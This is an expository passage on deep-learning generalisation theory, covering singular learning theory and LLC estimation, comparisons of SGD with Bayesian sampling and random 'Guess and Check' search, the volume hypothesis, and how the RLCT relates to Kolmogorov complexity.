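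*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies an actual network, which is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. Each input gets a direction in the plane of the two hidden units, and in good solutions these directions form a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves one input out and has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three weights that the pentagon leaves free. According to the two leading terms of the free energy, the hexagon becomes more probable than the pentagon at about 445 examples.

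On this account, a Bayesian learner with little data prefers a less accurate solution that needs less precise weights, and it moves to a more accurate one when there is enough data to justify the extra precision. Structural risk minimisation makes a similar trade-off, but with a penalty that the theorist chooses rather than one that comes from the geometry of the loss.

### Estimating the LLC

Exact values of λ are known only for a few kinds of model, of which deep linear networks are the most realistic. For others, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by drawing random weights near a trained setting w*. They sample from the distribution proportional to

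exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the sample near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

This works because, if the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, weights sampled in this way have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). The recommended value from theory is β = 1/ln n. For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average excess loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92 for λ.

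The sample comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a modified form of SGD. SGLD starts at w*. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise to every weight. The average loss along the path, excluding an initial period, gives the estimate.

In tests on more than 500 random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the method's estimates were close to the theoretical values. They were also close when SGD had found w*, as is usual in practice. A few sampling runs on the larger networks failed numerically.

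The settings need care:

- If the steps are too small or too few, the sample does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the run becomes unstable and the estimate is too high.
- The estimate can be negative if the sample wanders to weights with a lower loss than w*.
- A strong pull γ hides the geometry that the estimate is supposed to measure, while a weak one lets the sample reach other minima. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region large enough to capture the volume of one minimum but not its neighbours.

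The theory also has a gap, because Lau and colleagues only conjecture that replacing a sharp boundary around w* with a soft pull towards it leaves the coefficient unchanged.

The problems are worse for language models. Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The recommended β gave unstable results, so they set nβ to 30 and ran chains of 100 or 200 steps. The estimates were only in the hundreds, which they list as unrealistic for networks of this size. One possible reason is that the sampled models were much worse than the trained model. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that their loss was on average 3.3 higher, so they typically gave the right token about a twenty-eighth of the probability that the trained model gave it. This is far from the limit of tiny excess loss that λ describes. Urdshals and colleagues therefore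 compare estimates only within one model, using the same settings throughout training.

### The LLC during training

Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most of the networks reached a training loss near zero, so their empirical risk was almost the same, but their LLC estimates differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC. This fits the idea that SGD's settings control complexity, but it is a correlation. The same settings might improve accuracy in some other way and lower the LLC as a side effect.

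The LLC also changes as a network learns. In the toy model with six inputs, SGD moves between polygons in steps, and at each step the loss falls while the LLC rises. These steps resemble the plateaus and drops that Zhang, Saxe and Latham found in linear networks. Lau and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between loss and λ might describe such stages in general, whereas earlier theories needed a different measure of complexity for each model.

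Similar studies have tracked transformers during training. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and co-workers used LLC estimates to locate the stages in which a small language model learns to use information from earlier in its input. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* uses them as its main tool for tracking networks as they learn to sort lists. Urdshals and colleagues cite this and other work as evidence that some abilities appear just when the LLC changes sharply. In the Pythia models they studied, however, the LLC rose smoothly during training in all but the three smallest. They also found that checkpoints with a higher LLC tended to be harder to compress.

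### From Bayesian learning to SGD

The resemblance between SGD and Bayesian learning in the toy model is suggestive, but the two processes differ. The free-energy formula predicts the stages a Bayesian learner passes through as the number of examples n grows. SGD passes through similar stages as it takes more steps on a fixed dataset, but the formula has no term for the number of steps. A Bayesian learner also weighs every region of weight space at once, while SGD has a single setting of the weights and can reach only the regions its path allows. Urdshals and colleagues say that the Bayesian results have mature explanations, but that the SGD results remain empirical. Lau and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that a low LLC attracts SGD.

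Some researchers have tried to connect SGD with the Bayesian posterior. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, if SGD settles locally into a distribution, that distribution is close to a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which weights are accessible.

*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) gives a more informal argument, based on the noise that random batches add to every gradient. Once the differences in loss within a region are smaller than this noise, SGD can make no further progress on average, and the region is effectively flat. SGD would then encounter many more "singularities" than the exact loss contains. If this is right, the volume that matters for SGD is the volume at the noise level, where the exponent may be quite different from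 the one in the limit of zero excess loss.

### What the theory explains about generalisation

A reply to Joar Skalse's 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* separates two puzzles: how models with so many weights can generalise at all, given penalties such as the BIC, and why neural networks in particular do so.

SLT gives a good answer to the first puzzle for Bayesian learners. The correct penalty is λ rather than d/2, and λ can be much smaller, so a huge number of weights need not lead to a large error. This shows that good generalisation is possible but does not explain why it happens. By 2026 supporters of the theory were making this distinction themselves and did not claim that SLT explains why networks trained by SGD generalise.

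Solving the second puzzle requires explaining why the functions with low λ are the ones that fit real data. The free-energy formula favours low λ whatever function the weights compute. Skalse objects, using polynomials as an example, that λ depends on how a model's weights encode its functions, so a preference for low λ need not be a preference for simple functions. Lau and colleagues accept that a bias towards low LLC would not by itself explain the simplicity bias of neural networks. The theorems take the parameter-function map as given, and nobody can calculate λ from the architecture for realistic networks.

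### Do the leading terms dominate?

The remaining dispute is about how large the terms are that the formula treats as small. The theorems fix a network and let the number of examples grow without limit. Eventually there are more examples than the network could memorise, so memorising solutions no longer fit the training data as well as generalising ones. The puzzle in the random-label experiment was that both kinds of solution fit equally well, and there the weights far outnumbered the images.

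Supporters reply that physicists and statisticians routinely use such expansions in this way. An approximation that becomes exact for large n is often good for moderate n, and Watanabe's textbooks contain examples with quite small samples. On this view, only experiments can show where the formula applies. Critics answer that one can also estimate the neglected terms, and they suspect that large networks usually generalise long before n is large enough for the leading terms to dominate.

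The neglected terms could change the comparison between regions A and B. The leading terms favour B most strongly at 1,000 examples, where its free energy is 59 lower than A's. Any constant difference of more than 59 in favour of A would outweigh B's advantage at every sample size. Each direction of ordinary curvature adds half the logarithm of that curvature to a region's free energy. If B's loss were 13% more curved than A's in 1,000 directions, that would add 61 to B's free energy. Networks with millions of weights have far more directions than that, so a constant difference of this size would not be surprising.

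*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the same point in general terms, warning that with finite data the errors may be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. The post adds that the singularity has to be exact. If the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.000001·w², the second term dominates once w is small enough, so λ is 1/2. But for any excess loss well above 10^(−12), the first term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. Since n examples can resolve excess losses of about 1/n, a learner would need around a trillion examples before the true λ mattered. An LLC estimate from a sample of realistic size would therefore be near 1/4, which is a better guide to what the learner does than the true RLCT.

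λ also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a solution counts as perfect whenever it labels every training example correctly, as in Guess and Check. Slightly changing the weights of a typical solution then changes no label, so the perfect solutions fill a region of positive volume. V(ε) therefore does not shrink to zero with ε, and λ is zero for all these solutions. The learner's choice among them then depends entirely on the volumes of their regions, which appear only in the bounded term of the free-energy formula.

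## Does it matter that gradient descent finds the network?

According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well occupy most of the volume among weights that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of fitting the data should generalise about as well as SGD. The most direct test of whether the optimiser matters is to compare SGD with Guess and Check, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data, so that which solution it finds depends on volume alone.

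The comparison is hard to run because Guess and Check is slow. Labelling 32 two-class examples by coin toss would get them all right only about once in four billion tries. Random networks can succeed in fewer tries, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers have therefore used either tiny datasets or indirect estimates of what random sampling would find, and their results conflict.

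### How often SGD reaches each function

When SGD runs at a constant learning rate, its noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that, with suitable settings, the long-run distribution of these weights can approximate a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argued that the probability of a true posterior sample falling in a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which grows with the volume of low-loss weights around it. Neither paper establishes that ordinary training of a deep network selects functions as Bayesian inference would.

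Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

P_SGD(f | S) = the share of successful training runs that end at f

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is again the prior, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. P_B is therefore the probability that Guess and Check returns f.

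In their main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions fit the training set. They trained the network from a million random starts, stopped each run at the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

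They could not sample P_B by drawing weights, so, like Valle Pérez and colleagues, they used the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. Each output of such a network is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. A matrix K of covariances between images, which one can calculate from the architecture, describes this distribution completely. Fitting the labels is then a matter of linear algebra. If y lists the training labels as +1 or −1 and s² is an assumed noise variance, the average output on a new image x is

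k(x) · (K + s²I)^(−1) · y

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the training images. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the resulting posterior and took the sign of each output as the label.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. For the common functions, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. They also agreed for several other optimisers and for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and somewhat less closely for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior is the primary reason why networks generalise and that the optimiser makes only second-order differences.

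The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10^30 functions makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of one probability for each image. The experiment therefore compares about a hundred numbers, most of them close to zero. Two accurate learners that tend to misclassify the same few badly written digits would agree on most of the common functions.

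Not every accurate learner agrees with SGD this well. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps, had an error of 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this test, an approximation to random sampling matched SGD better than an approximation to gradient descent did.

The more serious weakness is the Gaussian process itself, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks and cannot learn new features. Mingard and colleagues note that in 2020 Wenzel and co-workers approximated the Bayesian posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences from SGD. The squared-error version also favours outputs close to +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas Guess and Check accepts any output with the right sign. When Mingard and colleagues ran versions that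 require only the right sign, the match with the optimiser was looser, possibly because these versions needed a further approximation.

### Guess and Check on a few dozen images

Chiang, Ni and co-workers ran Guess and Check itself in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), which proposed the volume hypothesis under that name. They found that randomly sampled networks had similar test accuracy to SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, and concluded that the bias of SGD is only a secondary effect.

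In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and traced the similarity between SGD and Guess and Check to the way Chiang and co-workers had initialised SGD. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 images, and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fitted all 16. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and co-workers had done, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%.

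Guess and Check gave about the same accuracy under both initialisations, because rescaling the layers of such a ReLU network doesn't change the labels it predicts. The scale matters a great deal for SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy and its gradient nearly vanish as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to those images.

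Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and co-workers matched networks by loss. The raw loss of a network that fits every example depends on the size of its weights, so Chiang and co-workers divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For an identity matrix with k rows, which stretches nothing, this norm is √k, so the product can grow with width even when the function stays the same. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they found on the data. Wider networks found by Guess and Check did better at a fixed value of Chiang and co-workers' normalised loss, but worse at a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

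Two further tests provide evidence against the view that SGD generalises better than Guess and Check only because it keeps reducing the loss after the labels are right, while Guess and Check stops there. After a single epoch, networks trained by well-initialised SGD had normalised losses comparable to those of Guess and Check networks, and at equal loss they still had higher average test accuracy. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, it improved nearly all of them, and the results looked no different from those of ordinary training.

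In this experiment, Guess and Check made errors on 17.2% of test images, compared with 50% for random guessing and 3.7% for SGD. The architecture alone therefore accounts for most of the reduction in error from random guessing to SGD, although SGD makes fewer than a quarter as many errors as Guess and Check. A typical network that fits the 16 training images generalises much worse than one found by SGD, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for this dataset.

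Peleg and Hein found similar differences for a multilayer perceptron and a small residual network, on training sets of up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR10 images. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected those of Guess and Check, and it did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making the networks deeper consistently hurt Guess and Check's results, and either left SGD's unchanged or made them worse. They attribute this effect to the architecture, but expect it to disappear with enough data.

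### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves how the generalisation of Guess and Check depends on width and depth in a simpler model. The learner sees measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix W*, each a weighted sum of its entries, and fits them with a product of matrices W = W_d ··· W_1. Generalisation is measured by how well W predicts measurements independent of those in the training set. Guess and Check repeatedly draws all the factors at random until the training loss is below a chosen threshold.

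With two factors of width k, each entry of the product is a sum of k terms:

W_ij = Σ U_il · V_lj, summed over l = 1, …, k

For small k, the entries depend on one another because they share factors. With suitable scaling, they become independent normal variables as k grows, so the known entries give the learner no information about the rest. In the earlier table with known entries 1, 2 and 3, a very wide factorisation would leave the fourth entry with the same distribution, centred on zero, it had before the learner saw any data. Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width grows, Guess and Check generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

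Gradient descent does not fail in this way. An earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and co-workers guarantees that gradient descent generalises at any width, with probability approaching 1 as the width grows, if the network has two linear layers, the initial weights are small and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

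Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplication compounds the differences. After many layers, one singular value is far larger than the rest and the product is almost a rank-one matrix. Suppose that W* also has rank one and that both matrices have norm 1. Then W − W* has a rank of about two at most. The theorem assumes measurements that preserve the squared length of every matrix of rank two or less, up to a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. To a good approximation,

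‖W − W*‖² ≤ (sum of squared training errors) / (1 − δ)

W must therefore be close to W* if the training error is small. The probability that a draw that fits the training data generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

In experiments with rank-one 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as predicted. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh units, and less well with a variant of ReLU that the theorems do not cover.

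Both theorems depend on a special match or mismatch between the prior and the task. Depth helps because the prior concentrates on rank-one matrices and the target is one of them. Depth would presumably hurt if the target had a higher rank. Width hurts because the inputs are orthogonal. Each column of W is the network's output on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and an infinitely wide random network with linear or tanh units gives independent outputs on such inputs. Two images of a 7 share many bright pixels, so their outputs are correlated even at infinite width. The width theorem is therefore compatible with the good results that Mingard and colleagues obtained from a Gaussian process on MNIST.

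The width theorem also fixes the loss threshold before the width grows, so it leaves open whether Guess and Check would generalise with a stricter threshold at each width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out under stronger assumptions.

### Counting networks at intermediate dataset sizes

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Zhang and co-workers, supports the volume hypothesis on larger datasets. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, Yang and Zhang's team estimated how much volume corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. They used molecular dynamics, a physics technique that moves the weights like particles. At low training loss, the volume in many models was largest at a test performance at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example the effect disappeared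 when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and his co-authors suspected that the amount of data explained the difference from Peleg and Hein's results, and they tested amounts in between. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting states. Their basic network had 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible states. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of states with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

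Random draws would never find the rare states that fit the training data, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It starts with the same guess for every g(A, Q) and repeats three steps:

1. Flip a few weights at random and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate for the state's current accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

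The third step makes the algorithm less likely to return to accuracies it has often visited. If one test accuracy belongs to a million times as many states as another, the algorithm eventually accepts a move from the rarer accuracy to the more common one only about once in a million tries. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates of g have the right proportions. It then reduces the factor and repeats the process to refine them. To make this feasible, the researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and a 10-percentage-point window of test accuracy around the peak. With 300 or 600 training images, the runs took between 274 and 645 hours.

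For each case, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* compares the most common test accuracy among networks that make no training errors to the accuracy of gradient training. The table shows the results for the basic network on all ten classes. The last two columns divide the error of random sampling by the error of each kind of gradient training.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch descent | SGD | Error ratio to full-batch | Error ratio to SGD |
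|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On MNIST, the advantage of full-batch descent fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and his co-authors found a similar decline in most cases. They conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that, as the training set grows, the test accuracies of networks that fit the training data cluster more tightly around the peak of their distribution.

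But a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the ratio of random sampling's error to full-batch descent's rose from 1.7 to 2.2, so the relative advantage of full-batch descent grew. This ratio also rose from 30 to 600 images in both the deeper and the wider MNIST network, but it fell in all three networks on Fashion-MNIST. The ratio of random sampling's error to SGD's fell for the basic network on MNIST, but SGD did worse there than full-batch descent, and its accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs.

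The results on Fashion-MNIST therefore support the proposed reconciliation, while those on MNIST depend on how one measures the advantage. Random sampling did worse than both kinds of gradient training in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and size, so the claim that random sampling and gradient training perform equally well with more data extrapolates beyond 600 images. Mingard and colleagues' study of 10,000 images is consistent with that claim, but it relied on infinitely wide networks. Networks with weights of +1 or −1 may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

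They also think the volume hypothesis follows from the architecture's bias towards simple functions, so one can expect it to hold only when the target function is simple too.

### The volume around one trained network

Another approach is to measure the volume around a network that training has already found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01. They record the distance r and repeat this for many directions. If the network has n weights, the volume of the region is proportional to

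average of r^n over all directions

With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,300 times as much, so a few rare directions dominate the average. A sample will almost certainly miss them and give far too small a volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient records that the optimiser Adam already keeps. This method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat larger estimates as better.

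Scherlis and Belrose weight the volume by the distribution of initial weights to get a probability. For the Pythia language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from this distribution has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the true volume is much larger, or the trained weights lie far outside the range that initialisation normally produces. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

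When they changed the permitted KL divergence, the volume scaled roughly as the divergence to the power n/2, as it would for a regular model. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are well below n/2. They suspect this is because they measured changes in predictions rather than in loss, or because the weighting cuts off flat directions.

They also trained two networks with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, one normally and one "poisoned" by an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended in a region of smaller volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the networks' test losses also diverged.

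Scherlis and Belrose consider this result broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis. However, the hypothesis is about the total volumes of good and bad solutions, and comparing two regions does not determine those totals. If bad regions are each a thousand times smaller but a million times more numerous, Guess and Check will nearly always return a bad solution. Peleg and Hein's experiments take all regions into account, and the typical solution in them was worse than SGD's.

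The volumes of minima also depend on the dataset. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the minima found by training on a small dataset have the largest volume in that dataset's loss landscape, and that adding data changes which minima are large. This fits the suggestion that the volume hypothesis may fail for 16 images and hold for many thousands.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. In a simple valley, gradient descent shrinks the spread of weights exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the resulting distribution differs from the posterior. They defend the weaker claim that training ends in a low-loss region with probability proportional to that region's volume under the initial distribution. This claim can hold even if the optimiser distorts the distribution of weights within each region.

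### Do trained networks forget their initial weights?

If SGD chose between functions by their prior probability, its results should depend on the initial weights only through the prior P(f). Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the scale of the initial weights affects the trained network. They trained residual networks on CIFAR10 with 25 scales σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5, using ten random seeds for each, and recorded the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy.

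With nine layers, a batch size of 128 and a low initial learning rate of 0.001, SGD fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples at every scale. Yet its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, and training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 did not reduce this difference. With the same initial learning rate, the difference between scales was only 4 to 5 points for Adam, AdamW and Muon. SGD with a common recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation) reached 94.2% test accuracy, with a difference of 0.0 points between scales.

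The two-weight network u·v·x shows how gradient descent can remember its starting point. With x = 1, y = 1 and half the squared error, gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

du/dt = −(uv − 1)·v and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)·u

Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2(uv − 1)·uv, and the difference u² − v² stays constant. A run that starts with two equal positive weights ends at (1, 1), while one that starts with positive weights and u² − v² = 99.99 ends at (10, 0.1). Weight decay, the noise from finite steps and the rescaling in Adam all break this rule.

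Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how much of these effects accumulates during training, not on the number of epochs. For learning rates η_k, batch size b and weight decay λ, they use three totals:

| Source of forgetting | Accumulated amount |
|---|---|
| Noise of SGD with finite steps | (1/b) · Σ η_k² |
| Weight decay | λ · Σ η_k |
| Adam and similar methods | Σ η_k |

For SGD at the low learning rate, the first total was only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why longer training hardly helped. In other runs with weight decay, a total of 0.94 left a difference of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 reduced it to less than one point. The formulas come from simple linear models, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results rather than as a proven theory of deep networks.

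They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals after a convolutional layer, so multiplying all the initial weights by the same number hardly changes the network's labels. The prior over functions should therefore be almost the same at every σ_w, and the difference of 26.5 points shows that SGD at a low learning rate does not simply sample from that prior. But when the difference disappears, this shows only that the scale of the initial weights no longer affects how well the network generalises. The architecture, which was the same in every run, may still explain why it generalises.

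Peleg and Hein found that a poor initial scale could make SGD generalise no better than random sampling by Guess and Check, and the runs at a low learning rate had a similar problem. Comparing random sampling with badly tuned SGD will therefore exaggerate the case for the volume hypothesis.

### An experiment that could decide the question

Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Comparing it with the volume of weights that show the behaviour without training would extend Mingard and colleagues' comparison to networks of finite width.

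A more direct experiment would sample from all the weights that fit a full-sized dataset, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, and compare their test error with that of well-tuned SGD. The samples would need to match SGD's training error and its margins on the training images, so that a difference in test error could not be due to one method fitting the training data more closely. Langevin sampling can draw such samples in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that it would take unrealistically long to explore the whole weight space.

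To check whether the sampler had run for long enough, one could start it once from a good network found by SGD and once from a poisoned network that fits the same images. If both runs ended at the same test error, that would be good evidence that the error is typical of the networks that fit. An error close to SGD's would support the volume hypothesis, and a much higher one would mean that the optimiser contributes much of the generalisation.

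Even runs that are too short to meet could be informative, because the sampler tends to drift towards regions of larger volume. If test error rose steadily in a run started at SGD's solution, while the network still fit the training data, then worse networks would occupy more of the volume at least near that solution. If the poisoned network improved without any gradient from new data, that would be evidence for the volume hypothesis at a scale that Guess and Check cannot reach.

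## Do the RLCT and Kolmogorov complexity measure the same simplicity?

Most explanations of why networks generalise involve a preference for simple solutions. Mingard and colleagues usually take simple solutions to be functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, K, while singular learning theory ranks solutions by the RLCT, λ. These are different kinds of quantity, and for some learners they rank solutions differently, so evidence for one account does not necessarily support the other.

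| | Kolmogorov complexity K | RLCT λ |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A function | A setting of the weights |
| What else its value depends on | The reference machine | The architecture, the data distribution and the loss |
| Unit | Bits | Extra bits each time the allowed excess loss halves |
| Two settings that compute the same function | Always the same value | Possibly different values |
| Solution it favours among those that fit equally well | The function with the shortest program | The setting whose low-loss region shrinks most slowly |

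A learner with the prior 2^(−K) would learn much the same functions whatever its architecture. Parity has a very short program, so this learner would need few examples to learn it, yet Mingard and colleagues' networks can do worse than chance on it. A learner that prefers a low λ need not favour parity, because λ depends on how the weights produce the function. For the same reason, we cannot use λ to predict anything about a function without specifying the network.

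One way to relate the two measures is to count the bits needed to pick out the weights near a solution whose excess loss is below ε. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic corrections, this number is

constant + λ · log₂(1/ε)

The RLCT, λ, is only the slope, but a function's prior probability, which Mingard and colleagues relate to K, also depends on the constant. At realistic sample sizes, the constant can outweigh a difference in λ, as can the neglected terms in the free-energy formula. The two measures may therefore rank the same solutions differently.

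### Skalse's polynomial learner

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree up to four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1, so the functions 1, x and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function the best answer, but claims that x⁴ has the lowest RLCT because its weights can move in more directions without changing the function. The learner would then satisfy the assumptions of singular learning theory and still prefer the worst of these functions. Skalse adds that the same would happen with 500,000 weights and 50,000 examples.

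A direct calculation does not support this ranking. With one training example, the loss depends only on f(1), which changes in proportion to any small change in θ₁. The excess loss therefore grows as the square of that change, so λ is 1/2 at every solution.

We can also ask how hard each polynomial is to learn from inputs spread over many values of x. The excess loss is then comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. If the target is the constant 1, this sum is

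(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅)²

Each term contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2. If the target is x⁴, the first term becomes θ₁² and the last becomes (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)², but each still contributes 1/2. The two polynomials again have the same λ, so the comparison depends on their multiplicities. A product of five weights that has to equal 0 raises the multiplicity, because any one of the weights can be zero, whereas a product that has to equal 1 does not raise it. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the free-energy formula slightly favours the constant.

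Skalse's general point survives, because other learners do have the property he wanted. Consider one with a single weight a:

f(x) = a·x + (1 − a)(1 − a³)·x⁴

Setting a = 1 gives x, and setting a = 0 gives x⁴. If every training example has x = 1 and y equal to 1 plus random noise, the learner's error is f(1) − 1 = −a³(1 − a), and its excess loss is proportional to a⁶(1 − a)². The excess loss behaves like (1 − a)² near a = 1, so λ = 1/2 there, and like a⁶ near a = 0, where λ = 1/6. With a million examples, noise of variance 1 and a flat prior, the region around x⁴ has about 80 times the posterior probability of the region around x.

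This learner prefers the higher power only because of how its formula uses a. That preference doesn't contradict Watanabe's result on generalisation error, since both polynomials are exactly right at x = 1, the only input the data distribution produces. They differ on every other input except 0, and λ gives no reason to expect the better answer on those inputs.

### What the two sides agreed on

One commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* was unsure which of Skalse's polynomials had the lower RLCT, but granted that some learner would have the property Skalse described. The commenter replied that λ does not measure the complexity of a function in isolation. K measures how long a program for the function must be on a universal machine, whereas λ measures how hard it is to refine weights that are already almost right. A learner may make refinement easy near x² and hard near the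 constant 0, however odd that seems. Skalse answered that his example was meant to show exactly this.

Another commenter called the polynomial learner pathological and expected λ and K to correlate reasonably well in practice. As evidence, the commenter cited a small network whose posterior favours a solution with one hidden unit over one with two. Skalse agreed with both points and thought that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he objected that the mathematics of singular learning theory doesn't establish this.

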